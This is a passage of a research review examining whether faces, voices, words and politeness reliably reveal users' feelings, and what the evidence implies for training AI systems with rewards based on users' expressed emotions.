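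A company with millions of conversations could discard three-quarters of its pairs and still have enough. But the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how often people smile without being pleased. If that rate is 15% instead of 5%, only 62% of the labels are right, and if it is 22%, smiles are no better than chance. Specificity therefore matters more than reliability for this purpose, and researchers have measured it least.

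However, a reward might only need to identify whether the user feels good or bad, not the exact emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to this idea. The study used 604 photographs of actors performing detailed scenarios, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. One group of people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and three experts coded the actors' faces. Only happiness, fear and surprise had the expected expressions with even moderate reliability and specificity.

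The researchers also used software to group the scenarios by their emotional ratings and looked for groups in which the actors had made similar faces. In one such group, the actors typically raised their cheeks, tightened their eyelids and pulled up the corners of their mouths. The scenarios in that group evoked happiness, interest, pride or surprise. Software could not have distinguished these four emotions by the smile alone, but all four can be pleasant, so software that only had to detect good feeling might have done reasonably well. But the study is only indirect evidence. The actors were posing, and the raters judged the written scenarios, so nobody measured what anyone felt.

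Le Mau and colleagues also asked people to judge the faces with and without the scenarios, and found that the scenario affected which emotion people saw. This fits Barrett and colleagues' advice that software should consider context. An assistant can do this using the text of the conversation. If the woman with the café plan scowls while she checks the figures for rent and wages, the text may suggest that she is concentrating. If she scowls on reading that she should not sign the lease, the scowl suggests anger or disappointment.

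A detector that uses the conversation as context may classify an ambiguous face as unhappy because the answer contained bad news, which usually makes people unhappy. That classification may often be correct, but it comes from the text, and the face adds little to what a model could predict without a camera. Developers would therefore need to test whether a model predicts users' own reports better with the face than from the conversation alone.

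### Cowen's case for richer expressions

Alan Cowen, whose argument for rewarding emotion appeared earlier, agrees that six emotions with six fixed faces are a poor description of how people behave. He thinks expressions are far more varied, blend into one another, differ in intensity and depend on context. He therefore wants researchers to learn the patterns from large amounts of data instead of deciding in advance what each emotion looks like.

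The main evidence on felt emotion comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included researchers from Hume AI and Google, showed people 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Participants filmed themselves watching, then chose which of 34 emotions they had felt and rated the strength of each. This produced 45,231 filmed reactions, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan.

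The study therefore measured felt emotion through self-reports but described the faces largely through observers' labels. Human raters judged what each person on film seemed to feel, and a neural network predicted the labels that raters would give. Cowen and other colleagues had used the same network in a 2021 study of the situations in which expressions occur. The network learned from observers' judgements, so its output does not in itself measure what someone feels. The 2024 study tested how well such labels predict people's own reports.

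A single face predicted the reports only modestly. The correlation with the average feeling that a video evoked was .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. Averaging the faces of many viewers raised the correlations to .70 and .80. Cowen and colleagues give a formula for how much averaging helps. If one face captures a share v of the variation that predicts the average feeling, the average of N faces captures

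N·v / (1 + (N − 1)·v).

They estimate v at 14.5% in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. Multiplying the square root of the result by the limits of .70 and .80 gives the middle two rows of this table:

| Faces averaged for each video | Correlation, United States | Correlation, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .26 | .14 |
| 10 | .56 | .39 |
| 100 | .68 | .70 |
| Very many | .70 | .80 |

This is the strongest evidence in favour of a facial reward, because a reward model also averages over many users. But the viewers in the study all watched the same videos, whereas an assistant's users ask different questions and get different answers. The reward model has to identify what similar conversations have in common and average over those. This is easy for a feature such as a joke or an apology, but much harder for one wrong number in a spreadsheet, which may upset only the users who notice it.

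Averaging also removes differences between people. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's faces with their own reports, about 70% of the variation in feeling that expressions explained was unique to the individual. Two people who watched the same video often felt different things, and their faces partly reflected the difference. The researchers could not say how accurately a face shows what a person feels, because they didn't know how consistently people report on 34 emotions. They conclude that facial movements do not indicate emotional states in the one-to-one way that the common view requires. Barrett and colleagues had argued something similar.

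### Which feelings show, and on whose faces

Cowen and colleagues found 21 distinct feelings in the self-reports but could distinguish only 12 from facial expressions. Amusement and joy were among the easiest to predict, with correlations above .9 for averaged faces. But joy and relief shared a facial pattern, as did sadness and anger. Satisfaction was one of the 21 reported feelings but had no facial dimension of its own. A developer would probably most like to detect satisfaction and relief, which are common after someone gets help with a problem, but the study suggests that a camera would pick up amusement more distinctly.

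Better software is unlikely to solve this by itself. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2017 competition in which 38 programs tried to detect individual facial movements in everyday images. Their accuracy was below 83%, compared with more than 90% for images taken under ideal laboratory conditions. Le Mau and colleagues abandoned automatic coding because it consistently miscoded certain movements. In Cowen and colleagues' later study, however, a neural network's labels predicted feelings about as well as human raters' labels did. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from the loose connection between feelings and facial movements, which would limit even a perfect detector of movement.

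Everyday use would probably give weaker results than the study did. The videos were meant to provoke strong emotions, while most answers from an assistant provoke mild ones. Cowen and colleagues also told participants to use their faces expressively, so that other people could understand their feelings. They added this instruction after some people in early trials said they had been suppressing their reactions. Users of an assistant get no such instruction, and those who hide their reactions from a camera would show fewer expressions for the detector to measure.

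The intensity of expressions also varied between countries. When a model trained to predict feelings from American faces was tested on Japanese ones, the correlation between predicted and reported feeling was only .01, mainly because Japanese participants moved their faces less. Expressions of joy and amusement, for example, were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe. When the researchers rescaled expressions relative to what was usual in each country, the correlation rose to .67. A company that used raw smile scores as a reward would underestimate its Japanese users' pleasure, and training would favour whatever pleased users in countries where people smile more broadly.

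## Do voice and words show what a person feels?

Even without a camera, an assistant always receives the user's words, and a voice assistant also receives the sound of their voice. When the woman with the café plan replies, "Wow. Thanks for nothing," a reader can tell she is annoyed. It is harder to tell what someone feels when they ask, "What if the rent goes up?" They could be worried, curious or pleased to be planning ahead.

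### Four kinds of measurement

The simplest method is to count words. Researchers list words that suggest positive or negative feeling, and software calculates what share of a text comes from each list. Psychologists mostly use the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Anyone can check why a text got its score, but the lists ignore context. If "wow" and "thanks" are both on the positive list, the sarcastic complaint "Wow. Thanks for nothing" scores as 50% positive.

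A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words. To estimate emotion from these numbers, researchers have to collect texts from people who also rated their feelings, then fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings from the numbers.

Prosody is the way someone speaks, including pitch, loudness and rhythm. One standard set contains 88 measurements of prosody. A speech embedding is like a text embedding, but a neural network computes it from the audio. It reflects what the person said as well as how they said it, so a good result with speech embeddings doesn't show that tone of voice reveals feelings.

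### What listeners hear and what speakers report

Most software that detects emotion in speech learns from listeners' labels, much as Cowen and colleagues' network learned from observers' labels of faces. Researchers usually test it against more labels of the same kind, so a high score is weak evidence that the software detects what speakers feel unless listeners usually judge those feelings correctly.

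El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested this kind of software against speakers' own ratings. They trained models on listeners' labels for more than 150,000 podcast segments, then applied them to 273 monologues from a different dataset, averaging about two minutes each. After each monologue, the speaker had rated their own valence (how negative or positive they felt) and activation (how calm or excited they felt). The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but also penalizes predictions that are too high, too low, too spread out or too bunched together.

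The best text model for valence scored 0.64 against listeners' labels but only 0.31 against the speakers' own ratings. The audio model for activation scored 0.48 against listeners' labels and 0.03 against speakers' ratings. Imitating listeners more closely would not have closed this gap, because the listeners themselves were often wrong. Their ratings, averaged over each monologue, agreed with the speaker's at 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation, so even a model that matched them perfectly would have been useless for judging how excited the speakers felt.

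Listeners and speakers agreed much more in a second collection (0.78 on valence), where actors performed conversations and then rated their own emotions while watching the recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings explains much of the difference. Someone who watches a video of themselves has the same evidence as a listener, and may rate how they look and sound as well as how they felt.

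### People who describe their feelings on request

One large study of felt emotion in everyday speech avoided listeners' labels altogether. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, used recordings from students on a psychology course at the University of Texas at Austin. Three times a day for three weeks, an app asked the students to rate how content, sad and energetic they felt. It then asked them to record a short clip describing their situation, thoughts and feelings. The researchers analysed 12,285 recordings from 934 people, with an average of 57 words each. They trained models on some of the students and tested them on others, which gave these correlations between predicted and reported feelings:

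| What the model received | Contentment | Sadness | Arousal (energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Word-list counts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Speech embeddings | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Prosody | 0.15 | none | 0.11 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Most of the information came from the words, and adding the other measures to text embeddings improved the predictions very little. The prosody model predicted the same level of sadness for nearly everyone, so no correlation could be calculated for that emotion. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of 0.37 means that about 62% of pairs of recordings are ranked in the right order, and a correlation of 0.15 means that about 55% are.

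The models could detect a feeling even when the student didn't name it. When the researchers blanked out explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "angry", the correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 for text embeddings and by 0.05 to 0.07 for word lists. The students had also described their circumstances, which affect how people feel. Talk of tiredness or illness, for example, predicted low energy.

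Several features of the study made the task easier than it would be for an assistant. The students had just rated their feelings when the app asked them to talk about them, so some may have repeated their ratings in words. The researchers also dropped 5,431 recordings with fewer than ten words or less than five seconds of speech, a rule that would have excluded most replies like "OK, thanks". Koch and colleagues also point out that the results show how well the models work for new people, not how well they track changes in one person's feelings.

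### Tone of voice without the words

In ordinary speech, tone and words change together, so it is hard to tell how much each reveals about a person's feelings. *Collecting Prosody in the Wild* (Koch, Bemmann and colleagues, 2026) separated them by having people in Germany read fixed sentences aloud into their phones, such as "The plate is on the round table," and rate how pleasant and how activated they felt. Across 9,877 recordings from 560 people, predictions from the standard set of 88 voice measurements had a correlation of 0.12 with people's ratings of activation and 0.02 with their ratings of pleasantness. A much larger set of 6,373 measurements did hardly any better.

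Poor recordings can't be the whole explanation, since the same measurements identified a speaker's sex with about 92% accuracy. But people may read a scripted sentence flatly whatever they feel. They also have little opportunity to laugh or sigh while reading, so the experiment doesn't show that the laughs and sighs Cowen's software measures are uninformative.

In *(Not) Hearing Happiness*, Weidman, Sun and colleagues (2020) used natural recordings instead. Across three studies, 20,197 participants repeatedly reported how happy they felt and provided audio of their speech and surroundings. The researchers tried three kinds of machine learning and two sets of sound measurements, but none predicted changes in happy mood much better than chance.

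*Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* reaches a more favourable conclusion. In this smartphone study, students' voices changed with their daily feelings, and measures of sound contributed more than measures of language. The associations were mostly within-person, so differences between cheerful and gloomy people's voices don't fully explain them. This suggests that prosody contains some information about feeling. However, a statistically reliable association can still be too weak to show how someone felt about one answer. The study also found no reliable association for arousal, although earlier research had linked arousal to the voice more consistently than it had linked valence.

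### When nobody asks about feelings

Assistants mostly have to infer feelings from what people say for other reasons. In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded students' everyday speech for about a week. Each student wore a small device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. The students also reported their positive and negative emotions four times a day. For the main analysis, the researchers matched 1,579 reports from 185 students with the words each student spoke in the three hours surrounding each report.

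LIWC's counts of emotion words had no significant association with the students' reported feelings, either within each student over time or between students. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a within-person correlation of about 0.12, so it is unlikely to have missed a strong within-person association.

The recordings did contain information about feelings, because people who listened to them could detect some of it. Up to six research assistants rated each student's emotions from about three minutes of audio per hour. Their ratings tracked changes in the student's own reports with a coefficient of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. The listeners could hear the tone, the words and what was going on, while the software only counted words. In everyday speech, many of those words don't express the emotion they are counted as. Sun and colleagues give the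 example of "great", which counts as positive even in "it was a great disaster". They also cite earlier work in which human judges found that about 30% of LIWC's emotion words, as people used them, did not convey the intended emotion.

These listeners did better than those of Weidman and colleagues, who found that human coders gave no additional insight into happy mood. The difference is puzzling because one of Weidman and colleagues' three studies used the same set of recordings. The number of listeners may partly explain it. Sun and colleagues began with three per student, found the combined ratings too unreliable, and added three more.

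The total number of words a student spoke was a better guide to their emotions than the number of emotion words. Students reported more positive emotion when they had talked more (a coefficient of 0.20), perhaps because they were with friends. In the smartphone study of students' voices, however, students made fewer utterances on positive days. How much someone says therefore depends on the situation as well as the feeling. A long message to an assistant might come from a delighted user with more questions or an angry one with complaints.

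Written posts gave a similar result. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day and shared their Facebook posts. Counts of emotion words did not predict how people felt, nor did their feelings predict the counts. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were consistently predicted the writers' feelings.

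Kross and colleagues also simulated having many more posts. The association between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant as the number of observations grew, but in three of their six models, positive words went with worse feelings or negative words with better ones. A company with millions of messages would almost certainly find a significant association, but it would have to ask users how they felt to know whether to reward or penalise the words.

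### Two minutes to a camera, half an hour with a stranger

*Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same five sets of word lists, including LIWC, to several kinds of speech and writing, which makes it easier to see how much the setting matters. It compared the results with people's own reports and, where available, with observers' ratings, facial expressions and voices.

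The strongest results came from 193 videos, averaging a little over two minutes, in which 49 people talked to a camera about their most positive and most negative experiences. Six measures of how positive the words were correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with the speakers' own reports and at 0.55 to 0.73 with observers' ratings. By Dunlap's formula, a measure with a correlation of 0.64 would put 72% of pairs of videos in the same order as the speakers' reports.

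But some of this success came from the choice of stories. The researchers who made the videos had asked for extreme stories, so software could do well just by recognising the topic, since a funeral is usually sadder than a wedding. The speakers also rated their feelings while watching their own videos, which may have made their ratings more like an observer's, as with the actors who watched themselves.

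In 602 written accounts of socially rejecting someone, the same six measures had much weaker correlations, of 0.07 to 0.20, with the emotions the writers remembered. All the writers described the same kind of unpleasant event, so the topic could not distinguish one writer's emotions from another's. They were also recalling a feeling that could date from any time in their lives, whereas the students in Koch and colleagues' study were reporting how they felt at that moment. An emotional subject is evidently not enough to make word counts accurate.

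The last set of recordings was the CANDOR corpus, a public collection of half-hour video calls between strangers who had been told to get to know each other. Participants reported how they felt before and after the call, and how they had felt during it. Munin and colleagues analysed each person's first call separately from any later ones, to see whether the results replicated. For feelings during the call, the correlations with positive words ranged from −0.13 to 0.02 in first calls and from −0.08 to 0.04 in later ones. None of the measures was significantly associated with better feelings in both sets of calls, and the reports from before and after the call gave no better results.

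One popular sentiment score failed because it adds up the scores of individual words, so a long enough text tends to reach the maximum. The researchers dropped it from this part of the analysis after 99.2% of the CANDOR transcripts did so. A developer who used it to set rewards for long conversations would reward almost all of them equally.

People who used more positive words also tended to look happier, with correlations of up to 0.26, but their facial expressions tended not to relate to their reported feelings in the expected direction. Words and faces can agree without either reflecting what a person feels. For instance, someone may smile and say pleasant things to a stranger out of politeness.

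Munin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the monologues and the calls. The self-reports may be partly to blame, because a single rating may be a poor record of half an hour. Or people's words may reveal their feelings mainly when someone has asked for an emotional story. A third possibility is that most of the calls were fairly pleasant, leaving little variation to detect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second fits the other studies best. Even word counts revealed students' feelings to some extent when the students were describing them into a phone, but not for students going about their day.

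### What the CANDOR results mean for GELI

In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used these same CANDOR calls to train the reward model for GELI, a method that uses facial expressions to help divide a person's rating of a conversation among its turns. They also took conversations from CANDOR for the assistant to continue, and they used the dataset again in their 2025 follow-up. The rating that GELI divides is the same kind of report that Munin and colleagues compared with words and faces.

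Their results undermine one reason for trusting GELI's facial labels. GELI counts a positive expression on the listener's face as a sign that the turn went well, but in these recordings, people who looked happier on average did not report having felt better. GELI's results are consistent with this. A reward model that used only the text and the overall ratings reproduced the ratings with an average squared error of 172, compared with 245 for guessing the average every time. Adding the facial labels raised the error slightly, to 177.

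The facial labels could still be right about individual turns, because Munin and colleagues averaged each person's expressions over the whole call and compared people. Suppose Ana smiles during 60% of turns and Ben during 10%, because Ana smiles more by habit. Their averages would not show who enjoyed the call more. But each might still smile more often at the turns they enjoyed, and GELI relies on those differences between turns. CANDOR can't confirm that people smile more at the turns they enjoy, because participants did not report their feelings turn by turn.

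The text of a conversation may still be informative despite these results. Munin and colleagues tested word lists, whereas GELI's reward model starts from a language model that processes whole sentences. The drop in error from 245 to 172 suggests that the text contains information about people's enjoyment that word lists miss.

### Language models as judges

A language model that reads whole messages can avoid many of the mistakes that word lists make, such as treating "a great disaster" as good news. Recent tests against people's own reports show how much this helps.

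The best result comes from *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026), an entry in a research competition. American service workers answered "How are you feeling?" many times and rated their valence and arousal. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted their ratings with correlations of 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for a simpler model based on text embeddings. These correlations reflect both differences between people and changes within each person. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of 0.67 means that the predictions put 73% of pairs of answers in the right order for valence.

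Nearly half of the answers in the training data were just lists of feeling words, which may be easier to interpret, but GPT-5 did about as well on full essays alone (0.69 for valence and 0.50 for arousal). The workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, though, so the test shows how well a good reader can do under the most favourable conditions.

In conversation, the same kind of model can mistake the emotion in a story for the speaker's present feeling. For *Emotion Transcription in Conversation*, Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues (2026) collected 1,002 short text chats in Japanese. In each chat, one person told the other about an emotional experience, and after every message its writer described what they were feeling at that moment. One driver recalled nearly hitting a cyclist who had no lights, and said their relief had later turned to anger. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model,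 described the driver as afraid, relieved and angry, but the driver had reported being happy that the other person understood.

GPT-4.1's descriptions scored only about 14% against what people reported. The score combines how much of its description was right with how much of the person's own description it covered. The scoring was strict, because a correct emotion with an unconfirmed reason counted as a miss. A reward needs much less detail, so the score exaggerates the difficulty of reading emotion for that purpose. In the cyclist example, though, GPT-4.1 got even the basic direction of the driver's feelings wrong. A reward based on its description would have penalised a sympathetic reply that made the driver feel better.

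A smaller model Tanaka and colleagues trained on these self-reports got the driver's feeling right. It may have learned that people who tell a stranger about a fright often welcome sympathy. That is useful, but it only describes how people usually feel, and it would give the wrong answer for a driver who was annoyed by the sympathy. Even after this training, the model's overall score was also about 14%.

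Other studies suggest that language models are now better than human readers at identifying emotions in text, but that both miss a lot. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions they thought they had expressed in 729 of their own social media posts. Five language models averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Readers therefore often missed emotions that the writers thought they had expressed, which may differ from what the writers felt.

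For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) removed the feeling words from more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, then asked language models to fill them in. The models rarely found the exact word, but some could identify the basic emotion behind it. Telling good feelings from bad ones matters more for a reward based on users' emotions than telling "panicked" from "afraid".

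Language models clearly outperform word lists on text in which people discuss how they feel, but results on that kind of text still differ from results on ordinary conversation. Newer models may infer more from context, but they still won't be able to reliably tell users' feelings apart when two users who feel differently send the same message.

### Which of these does a request resemble?

Someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error describes the task, much as two strangers on a call talk about their jobs and home towns. Most requests for practical help therefore resemble the unprompted speech in which word counts failed to show what people felt. Koch, Harari and colleagues suggest comparing diary-style recordings with task-focused dialogue, because they expect that their results depend on having asked people about their feelings.

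A user's reply to an answer is somewhat more promising evidence than a half-hour call, because it often concerns the answer itself. "That fixed it, thank you!" is clearer than anything in a general chat about home towns. But users of Google's coding assistant seldom wrote such things, and only about 8% of turns had detectable sentiment.

People also use assistants to talk about their lives, and those conversations are closer to the diary recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each of their monologues from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered personally to the speaker. When the same model then predicted the speaker's valence, its agreement with the speaker was 0.80 for monologues with the highest score, 0.49 for the next highest, and close to zero for those with a score of 1 or 2.

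These figures may overstate the effect of personal importance, because the model could have given high importance scores to whatever was most obviously emotional. The researchers found almost no correlation between importance and valence (0.01), but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the correlation could also be near zero if very happy and very unhappy monologues both got high scores.

If the pattern holds for assistants, an assistant trained with a reward based on emotion would learn mostly from emotional conversations. Suppose 10% of conversations are personal, and the software orders 73% of the pairs from those conversations correctly but does no better than chance on the rest. It would be right about 52% of pairs overall, and only the personal conversations would provide a useful training signal. The assistant could then learn what comforts people who are upset, and might use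 the same style when helping with spreadsheets and tax returns.

Developers could get clearer evidence of how users feel about an answer by having the assistant ask them. But the main advantage of expressed emotion is that users provide it without being asked. If the assistant is going to ask a question, it could ask whether the answer helped.

The woman who sent the café plan cares a great deal about it, so software should read feelings best in conversations like hers. But greater accuracy would only make training penalise the honest advice more consistently.

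## How do display rules and politeness change what users show?

People often hide what they feel or show something they don't feel. A guest praises a dry cake, and a waiter smiles at a rude customer. When the assistant gave the woman with the café plan its figures, she wrote, "Wow. Thanks for nothing." If an accountant friend had given her the same figures, she might have said, "Thanks, that's really useful," and gone home upset. Software could correctly classify the emotion expressed in both replies and give them opposite scores, even though the advice and her disappointment would be the same.

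### Rules about what to show

In 1969, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the term "display rules" for social norms about which emotions to show, hide or feign, and to whom. In their account, an emotion prompts much the same facial expression in everyone, and people then adjust it to suit the people around them.

People can show an emotion as they feel it, tone it down, exaggerate it, mix it with another expression (such as a smile that softens a complaint) or mask it with a different one. Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2005) built a questionnaire around these five options in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge*. People can also feign an emotion when they feel nothing. For a reward based on expressions, masking is worse than toning down, because a user who covers irritation with a smile turns the penalty into a reward. Toning the irritation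 down only weakens the penalty, perhaps from −0.8 to −0.2.

In a classic study, researchers secretly filmed American and Japanese students watching stressful films. When they watched alone, both groups made much the same negative faces. When they watched again with an experimenter in the room, the Americans still looked distressed, but many of the Japanese students smiled, which a smile detector would have misclassified as enjoyment.

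Matsumoto (1990) proposed in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules* that cultural differences in display rules depend on how individualistic a culture is and how readily its members accept inequalities of power. Americans and Japanese rated how appropriate various emotions were in different situations. According to a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook's summary, the Americans found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while the Japanese found them more appropriate with outsiders or people of lower status.

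*Mapping Expressive Differences Around the World* (Matsumoto, Yoo and Fontaine, 2008) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Across cultures, people endorsed showing more emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders. Individualistic and collectivistic cultures differed in how much expression they endorsed overall and in their norms for particular emotions.

These surveys measured what people consider appropriate to show other people. They don't show whether users apply the rules for a friend, a stranger or a servant when they talk to an assistant. If users treat it as a low-status outsider, the 1990 results suggest that Japanese users might be franker with it than with their friends, while American users might be less frank.

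### Smiles for an audience

The theory of display rules assumes that people start with a true expression and then edit it. A rival view holds that people make faces mainly to influence others, so there may be no unedited expression to recover. On this view, faces are "tools for social influence" (Young, 2018, *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*).

Some of the earliest evidence came from a bowling alley, where Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, recorded what happened after 1,793 balls. Bowlers often smiled when they were looking at and talking to other people, but not necessarily when they had bowled well. In a second set of observations, the researchers could also see bowlers' faces while they were looking at the pins. After a strike or a spare, 4% smiled while still facing the pins, and 42% smiled once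 they had turned round (*The Psychology of Smiling*). In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares this to the way other primates bare their teeth to appease or befriend members of their species, and reports that the study has been successfully replicated several times.

However, a smile may take a moment to develop, and the bowlers were turning round in that moment. The observers also didn't know how happy each bowler was. *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (Fridlund, 1991) dealt with both problems by varying the company people had and asking them how they felt. Sixty-four students watched a 13-minute tape of babies, a playful dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch, while electrodes measured activity in the cheek muscles that produce a smile. A quarter came and watched alone. The rest brought a friend, who either sat beside them, supposedly watched the same tape in another room, or supposedly took psychological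 tests down the hall.

Students smiled least when they had come alone, slightly more when they thought their friend was taking tests, and most when they thought their friend was watching too. They smiled about as much whether that friend was in the room or elsewhere. Their reported happiness did not follow this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 58 for students who had come alone and 54 for those who thought a friend was watching elsewhere, and the differences between the four groups could easily have been due to chance.

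Fridlund also described the experiment to 24 psychology students and 5 graduate students who specialised in faces and emotion. Both groups wrongly predicted that happiness and smiling would rise together. The same intuition makes smiles look like an obvious reward.

Fridlund's experiment shows that company can change how much people smile without noticeably changing how happy they say they are. It doesn't show that smiles are unrelated to happiness, because with only 64 people, Fridlund could have missed a correlation as weak as the .30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found on average across studies.

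Even an imagined audience can affect how much people smile. In *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) found that people smiled more when they imagined enjoying themselves with others than when they imagined doing so alone. A user who smiles at an answer may be thinking of a friend they plan to send it to.

If, as one theory holds, people change how they express a real feeling to follow a display rule, developers could in principle work out which rule a user followed and estimate the original feeling. If, as the other holds, people smile to get something from a listener, such as goodwill or another joke, a user's smile is better evidence of what they want the assistant to do next than of whether it has helped.

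### Does a computer count as an audience?

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007, *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*) gave 40 students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Everyone heard the same ten recorded questions in a distorted voice, but half believed the interviewer was a person and half believed it was a computer program. On average, students smiled during 13% of the questions if they thought the interviewer was a person and 8% if they thought it was a computer. They also filled silences more often for the supposed person (47% compared with 28%).

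The two groups reported similar emotions after the interviewer told them whether they had got the job. Students who got it were more excited than those who didn't, whichever kind of interviewer they thought they had. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed modest differences in feeling. Still, as in Fridlund's earlier experiment, the supposed audience changed what people showed more clearly than what they felt. An assistant may therefore get fewer smiles than a human adviser who gives the same help.

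### Why people soften complaints and say thank you

Social rules also affect what people say. The best-known theory of politeness, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, starts from "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. People want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Criticism threatens the wish for approval, and a request threatens the wish to be left alone. Brown and Levinson describe the weight of such a threat as

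W = D + P + R,

where D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the criticism or imposition is in their culture. The heavier the threat, the more carefully people express it.

Suppose a colleague writes a spreadsheet formula that gives the wrong total. A blunt person says, "That's wrong." A friendlier one says, "Great start! Could we just fix the total?" Someone more deferential says, "Sorry, I may have explained this badly, but could you take another look?" Others hint ("I was expecting a bigger number") or say nothing. All five respond to the same failure, but sentiment software might score the blunt one as negative, the friendly one as positive and the rest as neutral.

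Thanks can also be misleading. Thanking someone acknowledges their effort, whether or not it helped. "Thanks, I'll try that" needn't express any feeling, and it can't report a result because the user hasn't tried the suggestion yet. "Thanks, that fixed it" is much better evidence, mainly because the user says the problem is fixed.

Taken literally, the formula predicts that people will be blunt with an assistant, because the assistant has no power over them and most users presumably don't think it has a self-image to protect. But people may be polite out of habit, so experiments are needed to test whether they are in fact blunt.

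### Are people polite to computers?

Aharoni and Fridlund cite a 1999 study by Nass, Moon and Carney as evidence that people are polite to machines. Experienced computer users took a lesson from a talking computer and then a test, after which the computer praised its own teaching. A third of them then used the same computer to rate its performance, a third used another computer across the room, and a third used paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave significantly higher ratings. The result held in a follow-up with a computer that used only text. People did this even though they insisted they weren't following rules of etiquette.

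Later results were mixed. *Media Equation Revisited* reports that when 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character, their politeness, meaning how favorably they evaluated Max, depended on who or what asked for the evaluation. By contrast, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports that 25 people who tried handheld computers and a smartphone listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present.

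Even if people are polite to computers, they may be more polite to other people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had participants type messages to a computer that gave scripted replies. According to Aharoni and Fridlund's summary, participants behaved more sociably when they thought they were talking to a person. This is compatible with the 1999 experiment, which compared a computer with another computer and with paper, but not with a human teacher.

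Politeness can also distort users' answers when an assistant asks whether it helped. If users don't want to be rude to the assistant, they will give it higher ratings when it asks than they would on a separate form. Comparisons between answers would still be accurate if politeness raised every rating equally, but users have no need to soften their rating of a good answer. Suppose a user would honestly rate two answers at 9 and 3 out of 10, but politely raises the 3 to a 7. The gap shrinks from six points to two, so random errors can more easily reverse the order.

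These experiments all used machines much worse at conversation than current assistants, so the size of the effect may have changed. More recent conversation logs contain plenty of blunt messages. In a study by Nam and colleagues, a Google developer told the coding assistant, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", which few people would send to a colleague. Without a human listener to offend, people may express anger more honestly and confide more.

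Users may equally express nothing. About nine in ten of the follow-up messages that Nam and colleagues scored were neutral. The software rated about 0.2% of all turns extremely negative and about 0.03% extremely positive. So the lack of a human audience could make a complaint better evidence of failure but silence even harder to interpret.

### Finding praise and complaints in chat logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users give without being asked. They divided it into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, correcting an error, and asking for a clarification that the answer should have included. Only some of this feedback is emotional. A user can calmly rephrase a question, and a correction such as "No,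 I meant the 2023 figures" is useful whatever the user feels.

One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with language models. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback, and only 9 of those instances were praise. In the rest, users rephrased their request (37 times), pointed out an error, with or without correcting it (31 times), or asked for clarification (24 times).

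The researchers then had an open language model, Mixtral, search for the same categories. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched the human annotations. Those matches made up 58% of the feedback the humans had found. Mixtral never mistook praise for a complaint, and some of its errors were debatable. For instance, after a chatbot explained how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral treated this as a request for missing information, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

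Mixtral did far worse when the researchers replaced the categories with a general instruction to find signs of satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5. It returned 693 passages, and none matched the human annotations. Many were the users' original requests, written before the assistant had answered. Newer models would probably avoid this mistake, but the result shows why developers should define the behaviour they want a detector to find instead of asking it how pleased the user is.

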